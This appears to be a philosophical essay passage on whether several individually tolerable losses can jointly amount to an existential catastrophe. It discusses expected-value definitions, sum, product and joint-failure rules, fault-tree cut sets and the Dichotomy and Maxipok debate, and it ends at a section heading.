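# Whether many tolerable losses can together rule out a good future (the "fail wall" question)

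## What a "fail wall" is, and when a loss counts as a catastrophe

A society that has used up its easily reached coal and oil and its richest ores can still prosper because it has the machines to reach the rest. A society that loses its machines in a war can rebuild them if it has fuel and ore near the surface and some record of how the machines worked. Losing that record would do little harm to a society whose engineers and factories are still working. But a society that suffers all three losses may never industrialise again. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes much the same case. After a cataclysm that destroyed present technology, people might be unable to recover if the most accessible coal, oil and minerals had run out, though surviving information about past techniques would help them.

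The phrase "fail wall" has no settled definition in the literature. Here it means a set of losses, each tolerable alone, that together amount to an existential catastrophe. A loss is tolerable if most of the expected value of humanity's future remains when nothing else is lost. An existential catastrophe is an event or period that destroys a large fraction of that expected value. Whether fail walls are possible, and how likely humanity is to face one, depends a good deal on how one makes these terms more precise.

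### Endurable and terminal harms

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk: one person, a local population or all of humanity. Intensity is either endurable, meaning people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope with it, or terminal, meaning the harm annihilates them or cripples them irreversibly. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a local population, a recession is endurable and a genocide is terminal. At the global level, the thinning of the ozone layer is endurable, and terminal risks are called existential risks.

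A harm can be very bad and still endurable. Bostrom counted a conventional world war and a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from either. He added that "endurable" does not mean acceptable or minor. "Tolerable" doesn't mean that either in the definition of a fail wall.

The grid classifies risks one at a time, so it has no category for two or three endurable harms that arrive together and remove the means of recovering from any of them. Two of Bostrom's categories of existential risk come close to covering this case. In a "crunch", human life continues but never develops much further, and the exhausted mines are one of his examples. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation drifts gradually and irrevocably away from everything worth having. But he described the whimper mainly as one long evolutionary process, and he thought a crunch was much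 less likely than a sudden disaster.

That paper defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom reworded this in 2013 as premature extinction or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened it to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and called extinction only the most obvious way that could happen. None of these definitions requires the harm to come from a single event. They do leave open what "potential" is, including whether it shrinks a little with each loss or can only be intact or destroyed.

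### Why the best possible future is the wrong measure

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compared candidate meanings of "potential" and concluded that, properly understood, it is equivalent to expected value. The expected value of the future is the sum of the values of the ways it might go, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 units, a 30% chance of one worth 40 and a 20% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is 50 + 12 + 0, or 62 units. If a war then changes those chances to 10%, 40% and 50%, the expected value drops to 26, a loss of 58%, even though the best future is still possible and nobody knows which one will happen.

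Greaves rejects the alternative of equating potential with the value of the best future that remains possible. In her case "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. People have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The best possible future has hardly changed, so by this measure humanity has lost almost none of its potential, yet the takeover seems clearly to be an existential catastrophe. Measuring potential by expected value gives a more sensible answer. If life under the regime were worth no more than extinction, and a successful revolt fully restored humanity's earlier prospects, the takeover would leave about 1% of the original expected value.

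She also worries, more pedantically, that almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore an extinct humanity. One could reply that only realistic possibilities should count, but calling a possibility realistic is a claim about its probability, which expected value already takes into account.

The choice of measure matters for fail walls because most losses only make good futures less likely. If we judged losses by the best future still possible, no number of such losses would add up to a catastrophe. Under expected value, they can together form a fail wall even if a good future remains possible, as long as its chance is small.

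Greaves also considers a more generous measure, which Ord had discussed: the expected value of the future given that humanity follows the best possible course. She objects that many of the scenarios that worry people, such as permanent dictatorship, are catastrophes because nobody expects humanity to act that well. The objection seems even stronger for a series of tolerable losses. A united and well-advised humanity could probably halt most such series partway, so under this measure most fail walls would by definition no longer count as fail walls.

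### How large a loss, and by whose values

Greaves measures a loss against a benchmark, the value that would go if humanity became extinct at once and painlessly. Her definition 4.3 then counts an event C as an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V is value, and p stands for the probabilities that the present evidence supports. p_C and p_X are those probabilities adjusted by supposing, respectively, that C happens and that extinction is immediate. The left side is the value lost if C happens, the bracket on the right is all the value there is to lose, and α is the threshold. Greaves suggests 90% for α but thinks 50% is also reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because the concept itself is vague.

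The adjustment from p to p_C is called counterfactual imaging. One supposes that C happens and asks what would follow, without inferring anything about what must have led up to it. Greaves gives the example of a dictatorship that is secretly permanent. If the public discovers the secret, it loses hope, but the discovery doesn't change the regime. Imaging correctly identifies the takeover, rather than the discovery, as the catastrophe.

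Her final version adds that the loss must be permanent. Without that condition, a sadist who tortured an astronomical number of people this century could cause an existential catastrophe even if life returned to normal by 2200. A reader's comment under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) raises a similar question with a real event, the prehistoric eruption of the Toba supervolcano. By the commenter's disputed figure, about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived it. The commenter reasons that while extinction had a high probability P, a fraction P of all future expected value was gone. Humanity then recovered, so the loss was large but temporary.

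Whether a loss is permanent depends, in turn, on what people can still repair. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, even harm on the scale of civilisation may not be existential, as long as humans survive and enough of civilisation's capacity and people's meaningful agency remains or can be recovered. Losses can interact here because people repair one loss with whatever the others have left intact, as when a society without machines needs surface coal to rebuild.

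All of this presupposes some view of what makes a future valuable, and critics have attacked the usual one. *Democratising Risk* traces the most popular definitions of existential risk to a "techno-utopian" outlook, on which a maximally developed technological future could hold enormous value and failing to realise that value would be an existential catastrophe. Someone with that outlook would count a permanent halt to space settlement as a vast loss, while someone who cares mainly about the quality of life on Earth might find it easy to bear. The same set of losses can therefore be a fail wall by one person's values but not by another's, and no choice of α removes the disagreement.

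Another complaint is about the threshold itself. The forum post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the field's vocabulary has turned rules of thumb into assumptions, and that these draw people away from expected-value analysis. A yes-or-no category would do little harm if nearly all likely futures were either very good or close to worthless, a claim known as Dichotomy. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from the research organisation Forethought, rejects that claim, and with it Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of giving sole priority to avoiding existential catastrophe. A yes-or-no category is worst at handling losses just under the threshold, and a fail wall can consist entirely of such losses.

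### Judging an event and judging a period

Under Greaves's definition 4.4, an existential catastrophe has occurred between two dates if the expected value at the later date is lower by more than a fraction α of what humanity had to lose at the earlier one. The definition does not require any particular event. The probabilities are objective chances at the level of ordinary events, such as the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, which President Kennedy put at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

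The two definitions can give different results. Suppose four permanent losses occur in sequence, each removing 20% of the expected value that remains, counting extinction as zero. The first leaves 80% of the original value, the second 64%, the third about 51% and the fourth about 41%. With α at 50%, no single loss comes near the threshold, but the period as a whole passes it because 59% of the value is gone. The fourth loss takes the total past the threshold, even though it is the smallest, at only about 10% of the original value. With α at 90%, these four losses fall well short, and the period would need eleven such losses to pass the threshold.

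Part of the trouble is that definition 4.3 is relative to a time. Greaves notes that this gives an odd result if everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year. An evaluator in 2023 who supposes that the takeover happened learns nothing new, so relative to 2023 the takeover counts as no loss. She thinks the puzzle has an answer, for instance that one should judge the takeover by the evidence from before it occurred. An evaluator who starts afresh after each of the four losses makes a similar mistake, because they measure each new loss only against the future that the earlier losses left.

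However, the definitions differ less than the arithmetic suggests, because 4.3 doesn't forbid treating "all four losses happen" as one event. That compound event takes 59% of the value. Greaves says it is natural, though not obligatory, to use a thicker notion of an event than this. She also prefers 4.3 on the whole, because the chances in 4.4 depend on the level at which one describes the world (chemistry, psychology and social science might each give different ones). Anyone who also prefers 4.3 can keep its probabilities and apply them to the compound event.

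Definition 4.3 is also why a tolerable loss has to be tolerable "with everything else intact". Imaging includes an event's later consequences, so if the first of four losses made the other three certain, it would count as the existential catastrophe by itself. In the case of the exhausted mines, the war that destroys the machines takes nearly everything because the surface coal and the records are already gone. Someone judging the war at that moment would be right to call it an existential catastrophe. It would have been tolerable only if the coal or the records had remained.

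### All the losses, or any one of many poor futures

The idea that many tolerable losses can together rule out a good future has two readings, which are easy to confuse. On the main reading, all the losses occur, and humanity bears them one after another until a good future is no longer possible.

On the other reading, humanity faces many alternative futures, most of them poor, and only one will happen. If thirty poor futures each have a 2% probability, the chance of avoiding them all is only 40%. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* gives a reason to take this seriously. It argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of feasible outcomes, because most plausible moral views set demanding requirements for a near-best future.

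The probabilities of alternative futures add up, but a set of losses that must all occur can be no more probable than its least probable member. Bostrom's "direct" method of estimating humanity's chances treats disasters as alternatives, subtracting the sum of their separate probabilities from one. Someone who applied it only to harms that are terminal by themselves would leave out every fail wall made of endurable ones. Ruling out one of the thirty poor futures makes a good outcome at most two percentage points more likely, whereas preventing one loss in a set may be enough to keep the rest tolerable.

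The second reading may not describe a loss. Greaves observes that if a middling outcome is already almost certain, arriving at it hardly lowers expected value. Suppose humanity has a 2% chance of a future worth 100 and a 98% chance of one worth 10. The expected value is 11.8, and ending up with 10 lowers it by about 15%, far below any threshold in use. Reaching the future worth 100 would be what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an enormous gain in expected value. Humanity's prospects in this case are poor from the start, so looking for a series of damaging losses would not explain them.

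### Five conditions

On the main reading, a fail wall is a serious prospect only to the extent that five conditions hold.

1. The separate losses must combine, as a sum, a product or a joint failure of safeguards that can replace one another, into a loss large enough to pass the threshold.
2. A loss must be able to be permanent, or nearly so, and still leave most of the future's expected value in place.
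3. The losses must last long enough to coincide, either through lock-in, in which an arrangement of power, values or institutions becomes practically permanent, or because new losses arrive faster than people repair the old ones.
4. One loss must make the next more likely, or a common cause must produce several at once, since a long list of independent misfortunes seldom comes true in full.
5. People must have reasons to accept each loss in turn, or must be unable to refuse it, while they could still have stopped the series.

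## How separate losses combine: sums, products and joint failures

Suppose humanity suffers nine permanent losses, each of which would remove 10% of the future's expected value if nothing else went wrong. Whether together they amount to an existential catastrophe depends on how they combine, and three simple rules cover most of the possibilities. In all three, the future's expected value starts at 1 and extinction counts as 0. The separate losses are d₁, …, dₙ, where dᵢ is the fraction of that value that loss i would remove on its own.

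### Adding and multiplying

Under the sum rule, every loss takes its fraction of the original value. What remains is

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Losses add up when the things lost contribute to the whole independently. If each of ten regions would supply a tenth of the future's value whatever happened in the other nine, permanently ruining any one of them removes 10% of the original total, and ruining nine removes 90%.

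Under the product rule, every loss takes its fraction of whatever is left. What remains is

(1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

A farmer who loses a tenth of her land and then a tenth of her yield per hectare keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of her harvest. Losses to the value of the future may also combine by multiplication if that value depends on both how many people there will be and how well they will live. Value then shrinks more slowly than under the sum rule. It takes seven losses of 10% to remove at least half of it, compared with five under the sum rule, and 22 to remove at least 90%, compared with nine.

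When two losses a and b multiply, they remove a + b − ab of the value, which is always less than a + b because the second loss applies only to what remains after the first. Splitting a loss into many smaller ones also reduces the total damage. A single loss of 90% leaves 10% of the value, whereas nine losses of 10% leave 39%.

Sums and products both allow fail walls, but not very surprising ones. In both cases, adding up the sizes of the individual losses never underestimates the total, so a 90% loss requires many losses or some large ones. A few losses that each look almost harmless can ruin the future together only if each does more damage because the others have happened.

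### Losing the substitutes as well

Losses have this effect when they remove each other's substitutes. Suppose there are n routes to a good future and any k of them are enough. The value that remains is

1 if at least k of the n routes are still open, and 0 if fewer are

Suppose a good future requires at least k of n routes to stay open. Losing the first n − k routes then does no harm, but losing one more rules out a good future. Under this rule, called joint failure here, the losses together can do far more harm than the sum of the harm each would do alone. Real cases would be less abrupt, since a route can be half open and people may do worse with fewer routes.

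Reliability theory, the branch of engineering that deals with how systems fail, has terms for such cases. A series system works only if every component works. A chain, for example, fails if any link breaks. A parallel system works as long as one component does, so people can still leave a room with several exits if all but one are blocked. Other systems fall in between and need some number k of their n components, such as an aircraft that can fly on any two of its three engines.

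If the components of a series system fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of theirs, a rule engineers call Lusser's law. Five components that each work 90% of the time make a system that works only 59% of the time. The product rule for losses can arise in the same way. If the future were worth nothing unless five independent things went right, its expected value would be proportional to the product of their probabilities. A setback that cut one of those probabilities by a tenth would also cut the expected value by a tenth.

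Engineers draw a fault tree to find out which failures could bring down a system. The failure of the whole system is at the top, the failures of single components are at the bottom, and logic gates connect them. As IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, the event above an OR gate occurs if any one of the events below it does, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. AND gates therefore represent redundancy.

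According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry adopted probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Haasl, Roberts and colleagues (1981), which became the leading guide to the method. NASA had abandoned such calculations after one produced an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and it recognized their importance only after the Challenger accident in 1986.

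A cut set is any set of component failures that together cause the failure at the top of the fault tree. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance*, a help page for reliability software, defines a cut set as minimal if removing any one of its members would leave a set that is no longer a cut set. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

A fail wall that works by joint failure is a minimal cut set with more than one member. The losses in a cut set together rule out a good future. When the set is minimal, a good future is still possible as long as at least one of the losses doesn't happen, so each loss is tolerable by itself. Minimality guarantees more than the definition of a fail wall requires, because it means humanity could bear any combination of these losses short of the full set.

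In the case of the exhausted mines, the danger depends on what the society needs to rebuild its machines. If either the surface coal or the records would be enough, the society is stuck only if it loses all three, so the three losses form one minimal cut set. If rebuilding needs both, losing the machines and either the coal or the records is enough to leave it stuck, so there are two minimal cut sets. The society is in more danger when it needs both, although the list of possible losses is the same.

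A larger example, also invented, has five routes. Suppose humanity is about to carry some grave moral error, comparable to the slavery of earlier centuries, into its long-term future, and that people could still correct it in any of five ways:

- Voters could replace the governments that uphold the practice.
- Courts could strike it down.
- Writers and preachers could turn public opinion against it.
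- Countries that never adopted it could press the others to give it up.
- Dissenters could leave and found a society without it, which others might later copy.

If any one route would eventually be enough to correct the error, the five losses form a single minimal cut set. Humanity could lose its courts, or both its courts and its elections, and still have a good future. If correction took three routes working together, losing any three would rule out a good future, and there would be ten minimal cut sets of three losses each. If it took all five, the system would be a series, and completely losing any one route would rule out a good future.

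Counting routes can also make the future look safer than it is, because several routes may depend on the same thing. Voters, judges, writers and foreign critics all need to find out what is going on, so total and permanent censorship would close four routes at once. Such censorship and a ban on emigration would therefore form a minimal cut set of two, though either would be tolerable without the other.

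Fault tree analysis comes from engineering, and it is less powerful when applied to humanity's future. Engineers who draw a fault tree for a reactor have a list of its parts and some record of how often each part fails, but nobody has such a list for civilisation. IEEE uses the term "undeveloped event" for an item whose causes the analysts have not examined, because it is outside their scope or they lack data. Nearly every item in a fault tree for civilisation would be undeveloped. The method is still useful for working out what would have to be true for a particular set of losses to be a fail wall, and which single safeguard would be enough to break it.

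### A future that needs everything to go right

*No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, contains the best-known use of the product rule in this field. They address the second reading of the fail-wall question, in which the poor futures are alternatives. They compare futures with the "best feasible future", one as good as the 99.99th percentile of the ways things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value.

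Moorhouse and MacAskill list ways in which a rich, free and peaceful civilisation could still fall far short. It might mistreat digital minds, or give them so many votes that human values disappeared. It might fill the galaxy with bliss when knowledge and friendship mattered too, or the other way round. It might let whoever reached the resources of space first keep them, or ban the most valuable goods because people found them unnatural. The inhabitants might be content and never notice any of these mistakes.

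To explain how one flaw could do so much harm, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as a product of N factors. Each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The average factor is 0.5 however many there are, but the expected value of the future is 2⁻ᴺ, or about 0.03 with five factors. A future at the 75th centile is then worth 0.034, while one at the 99.9th centile, which they use as the best feasible future in this model, is worth about 0.48. The same assumptions imply that fewer than 2% of futures would be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one factor is so low.

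In *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, MacAskill (2025) compares priorities by multiplying the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss this century by the value of the future if it does. With illustrative values of 80% and 10%, removing all risk of the near-total loss would add 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 72%.

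In fault-tree terms, the five-factor model has an OR gate at the top, because a very low score on any one factor is enough to lose most of the value. Each such score is a single point of failure, or a cut set with one member, and none of these losses is tolerable. A joint-failure wall is nearly the reverse, since it is a single cut set whose many members must all occur together.

Several milder shortfalls can together form a fail wall under the product rule. Before anyone has settled any of the five questions, each factor averages 0.5 and the expected value is 1/32. If people settle the first question at 0.4, a little worse than average, the expected value drops by 20%. Four such decisions would leave 41% of the initial expected value, as the four 20% losses did in the earlier example. That is below the threshold α of 50%.

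In the model, the second reading can also involve a real loss of expected value. When a middling future was almost certain from the start, reaching it lost little. Here a few excellent futures supply much of the average, and a calculation from the model's assumptions shows that about 60% of futures are worth less than half of the initial expected value. With α at 50%, humanity would therefore be more likely than not to suffer an existential catastrophe just by settling five questions in an ordinary way. It may be better to treat this result as a reason to distrust either the model or so low a threshold than as an alarming discovery.

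One reason to distrust the model is that its factors are random draws, whereas people will try to get at least some of these questions right. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this, and in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) they warn against inferring that great futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal make a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The low figures apply to a future in which nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcomes.

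The factors may not be independent. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers the opposite extreme, in which all the factors are equal, as they might be if every outcome depended on a single ruler's wisdom. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the expected value with five factors rises from 1/32 to 1/6. This is an argument for letting one decision-maker settle everything, even one who would do slightly worse on each question. MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but would treat it with caution because centralised power has a terrible record.

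Correlation between failures helps a series system, which needs every part to work, because it concentrates the failures in the same few futures. This calls for care if the future also depends on routes that can replace one another, because correlation makes those routes tend to close together, which harms a parallel system. The ruler who might get all five questions right would also be a single point of failure.

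The forum post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* raises two more problems. The first is that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction, yet humanity might spread suffering wildlife across the universe or create vast numbers of digital minds and ignore their interests. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a future with two moral disasters would count as good. A sum seems more natural for harms like these. The second problem is the number of factors. With hundreds of them, the average future might have only 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. In the uniform model, 67 factors are enough for that, and nobody has a principled way to decide whether humanity faces five moral questions or 67.

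The number of factors affects what people should do. In the comments under *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, Carl Shulman argued that if very many factors multiply, the others will still go wrong after people fix a few, so the future's value might rise only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best possible. He thought it far more valuable to protect worlds in which people would otherwise reach a good outcome, for instance by preventing a permanent dictatorship. MacAskill replied that this was right for 100 factors but perhaps not for five, and that people could also improve several factors at once. If Shulman is right, joint failures deserve more attention than the product model gives them. A world that tends to correct its mistakes probably has several ways of doing so, and losing all of them is one of the main ways it could be ruined.

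The right rule also depends on what one values. Moorhouse and MacAskill put the number of galaxies that humanity could affect at 20 billion. For someone who thinks that twice the resources, equally well used, would make the future twice as good, each lost galaxy is a small term in a sum. If someone instead thinks that value levels off, so that one flourishing galaxy would be almost as good as any future could be, the losses combine almost as a joint failure, because little value is lost until nearly every galaxy is gone.

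Someone who holds that second view could accept losing whole galaxies but be unable to tolerate one badly run star system, if the good and the bad in a future each level off separately. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* estimates that, in that case, using as little as one part in 10²² of a vast civilisation's resources for bad ends could keep the future from being mostly great.

### How large the largest step must be

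Whichever rule applies, there is a limit to how small every step towards a catastrophe can be. Suppose the future's expected value falls by 90% over n steps. The fractions that survive each step must multiply to 0.1. If every one of them were larger than 0.1^(1/n), their product would be larger than 0.1, so at least one step must cut what remained by

1 − 0.1^(1/n)

or more. For five steps that is 37%, and for 22 steps it is 10%. For a fall of one half, the 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.5.

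| Number of steps | Largest step, at least, if 50% goes | Largest step, at least, if 90% goes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 68% |
| 4 | 16% | 44% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 7% | 21% |
| 22 | 3% | 10% |

These are the smallest possible values for the largest step, and a series reaches them only if every step removes the same proportion of what remained. Under the sum rule, nine losses of 10% each remove a growing proportion of what remains. The ninth takes the value from 20% to 10% of the original, which is half of what was left.

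The limit holds however the losses combine, because it only compares expected value before and after each step. Good news between losses makes it stricter, since the losses must then also cancel those gains. The limit rules out the strongest version of the fail-wall idea, in which a few losses destroy nearly all of the future's value but each looks negligible when it occurs. With α at 90%, there must be at least four losses if none takes more than half of the remaining value.

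Humanity might not always get a clear warning. Nobody can measure the future's expected value directly, and a step of 37% may be hard to recognise without knowing the effects of the other losses. In a joint failure, the large step can also come at the end, when there is nothing left to save.

How much of the damage each loss does depends on how likely the later losses are. Suppose again that there are five routes, any one of which is enough, and that at every stage there is the same chance q that another route will close before people correct the error. If m routes remain open, the probability that all of them close is qᵐ. The expected value is therefore 1 − qᵐ, counting a good future as 1.

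| Routes still open | Expected value if q is 10% | Expected value if q is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.999% | 67% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 59% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% |
| 2 | 99% | 36% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

When further losses are unlikely, the first four together reduce the expected value by only about 10%, and the fifth eliminates the rest. Someone who dismissed each of the first four as minor would have been right on the evidence available at the time. The fifth is an existential catastrophe by any threshold, although the route it closes was worth no more at the start than any of the other four.

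When further losses are likely, expected value falls earlier. The prospect of the wall has already brought it down to 67% before any loss occurs. The first loss cuts that by 12%, and the next three cut what remains by 17%, 26% and 44%. By the time one route is left, 70% of the initial expected value has gone, so with α at 50% the period already contains an existential catastrophe while a good future is still possible. A foreseeable wall therefore lowers expected value from the first loss onwards, because each loss uses up part of a margin that humanity will probably need. If the first loss also made the later ones more likely, it would reduce expected value further.

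A loss can therefore be tolerable with everything else intact, which is what the definition requires, or tolerable when it happens, after other losses. Every loss in a joint-failure wall, including the last, can be tolerable in the first sense. But the losses can't all be small when they happen unless there are many of them or the threshold is low. For example, the permanent closure of the courts is a tolerable loss while elections, a free press, critical neighbours and open borders remain, but if those four have already gone, it removes humanity's last way of correcting the error.

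## Whether a loss can be permanent and still tolerable

In the case of the exhausted mines, using up the surface coal only makes a good future slightly less likely. A permanent worldwide ban on most music and painting would make even a good future slightly worse. People might live contentedly under the ban for ever, but every later century would be somewhat poorer than it could have been.

Either loss might belong to a fail wall. But Dichotomy, the claim that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or very good, rules out losses like the ban, which would permanently remove a tenth of the future's value and leave the rest in place.

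### Two clusters with little between

People usually invoke Dichotomy to defend Maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. The original case for Maxipok rests on the size of the future. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) estimated that Earth alone could support at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least as much as saving 100 million people. He had earlier used similar reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* to conclude that utilitarians should care more about making technological development safe than making it fast.

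Beckstead (2013) gave an early reply in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but pointed out that Bostrom's argument doesn't single out reducing existential risk, since many other actions may also affect that potential. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi develop this objection in their Forethought paper, *Beyond Existential Risk*, and in a shorter forum post, *Against Maxipok* (2026).

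They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if it does. The subscript x marks these quantities when someone takes action x, and b marks them under a baseline in which that person simply wastes the time or money. If a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, the overall impact of x is

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

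MacAskill and Assadi call the first term existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the second term trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens. Using up the coal lowers P, and the ban on the arts lowers K.

In their precise version of Maxipok, any action that is near-best on overall impact must also be close to near-best on existential impact in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. For instance, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. If that were true, people could ignore K and lose very little.

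Dichotomy would explain why Maxipok was true. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that, whatever anyone does now, the difference humanity's descendants make to the value of the universe has a strongly bimodal distribution. One cluster of futures lies near zero and another at some high value, with little probability between them, and no present action can produce a future outside the two. Maxipok follows if people can also change the odds of ending up in each cluster, and if differences in value within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters.

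Bostrom was more guarded, writing that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if plausible futures varied continuously from bad to good. Still, his classification fits a world where futures fall into two clusters, good and bad. His class "flawed realization" covers a humanity that reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", but he has no class for a future whose flaw is irremediable but mild.

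Even a strict Dichotomy would not rule out fail walls. Suppose a series of lost safeguards lowers the chance of reaching the good cluster from 80% to 60%, then to 40% and then to 20%. Together, these moderate losses remove three quarters of the expected value, although every possible future is still either excellent or worthless, as Dichotomy requires. A careful follower of Maxipok would object to each loss, since each lowers P.

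### If good societies converge

Dichotomy looks doubtful at first. A dictator whose regime could never fall might want to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything in between, and the value of the future would depend on those aims. MacAskill and Assadi still think three arguments for Dichotomy are worth answering.

The first comes from Bostrom, who suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible path. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. A planet captures any object that comes close enough, and perhaps any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would in time achieve 90%, while worse civilisations would drift towards zero.

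An economic argument supports the idea. Suppose people care about both themselves and doing good, but tire of personal luxuries much sooner than of doing good. As they get richer, they will spend a growing share of each extra sum on moral aims. In a civilisation with the resources of whole galaxies, even people with a weak moral preference would devote nearly everything to moral aims.

MacAskill and Assadi give several reasons for doubt. Some selfish desires hardly fade with wealth, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies as a hobby. The desire to be the richest person alive fades in someone who achieves it, but if many people have that desire, they can never all satisfy it. People may also have mistaken moral desires and spend the galaxies on endless temples. And the dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid any argument that could change his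 mind.

One reply in the forum discussion is that people who want to do what is right but are unsure what that is should come to agree as they pool their evidence. Pooling evidence would not bring agreement if one person simply wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows. Even if people did agree, the outcome they agreed on might not be good.

If convergence holds, a single shock such as a war or a decade of tyranny delays a good society without changing where it ends up. Several shocks together may still push it too far to recover. Suppose, for illustration, that a society is ten units inside the edge of the basin of attraction, and that each of three shocks would push it four units outwards. It would recover from any one or two of them. If all three occur before it has begun to recover, they push it two units past the edge, and it drifts towards the worthless cluster. The result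 is permanent even though each loss alone would have been temporary, so the outcome depends on how quickly the society recovers between shocks.

A permanent loss can help rule out a good future by moving the edge closer. If the society permanently lost its free press, and this moved the edge from ten units away to seven, two of the same shocks would be enough to push it over. The loss could still be tolerable in itself, because the society would still reach the good cluster if it met no more than one such shock at a time.

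Convergence may also depend on who or what is in charge. Cotton-Barratt wrote that near-optimal futures come from having a good process of reflection in charge, and that there is a sort of race to establish one before a bad process takes over (*Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, 2025). If that is right, the most worrying losses are those that damage people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, such as the closing of the courts and the press in the earlier example of the moral error.

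### If value has a ceiling

The second argument is that a very good future may not be hard to reach, because value has an upper limit and many futures come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people at any time, free, wonderfully happy and at peace, on an Earth restored to a natural paradise. Hardly anyone would give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. That suggests the better future could not be a thousand times as good as the utopia.

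In the mathematical version, the value of an outcome is f(W), where W is its total wellbeing and f always rises but levels off. MacAskill and Assadi mention the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises almost in a straight line from zero and then flattens just below 1.

With this function, it is easy to construct a fail wall entirely from permanent losses. Suppose that humanity is heading for a future with W = 3, and that each of three losses would permanently halve total wellbeing. The future's value starts at tanh(3), or 0.995. One halving reduces it to 0.905, a loss of 9%. Two reduce it to 0.635 and three to 0.358. Together they remove 64% of the value, more than twice the sum of three 9% losses. If the threshold α is 50%, three losses that are each tolerable alone together amount to an existential catastrophe.

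But a future worth 0.635 is the sort of intermediate future that Dichotomy excludes. For Dichotomy to hold, the ceiling must be low enough that nearly every surviving civilisation ends up close to it, even after a halving or two. It must also be high enough that humanity hasn't already come close to it, or there would be little left to gain from survival. MacAskill and Assadi see no reason to expect the ceiling to lie in that range.

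They also point out that a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes the right choice today depend on how happy ancient societies were and whether aliens exist. If a great deal of wellbeing already exists elsewhere, humanity can affect only a short, almost straight stretch of the curve. The first halving in the example would then remove about half of all the value humanity could add, so it would no longer be tolerable.

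A worse difficulty is that suffering seems to have no corresponding floor. A hell ten times as large seems roughly ten times as bad, even if a utopia ten times as large is not ten times as good. Suppose one utopia is nearly as good as any future can be, and each hellish star system makes things worse by a similar amount. Since about 10²² star systems are within reach, even a tiny chance of filling them all with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Maxipok would then be badly wrong, because the best course might be to let humanity die out. The idea of a fail wall would also no longer work, because it measures losses against what humanity would lose by going extinct, and on this view humanity would lose nothing.

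A forum reader objected to the last step, arguing that few people in the far future would have lives worse than death as long as they could end their lives, except for people tortured as a way to threaten others. This argument makes the hellish futures less likely, but putting their probability below one in 10²² would require a great deal of confidence.

### If only the best uses of resources count

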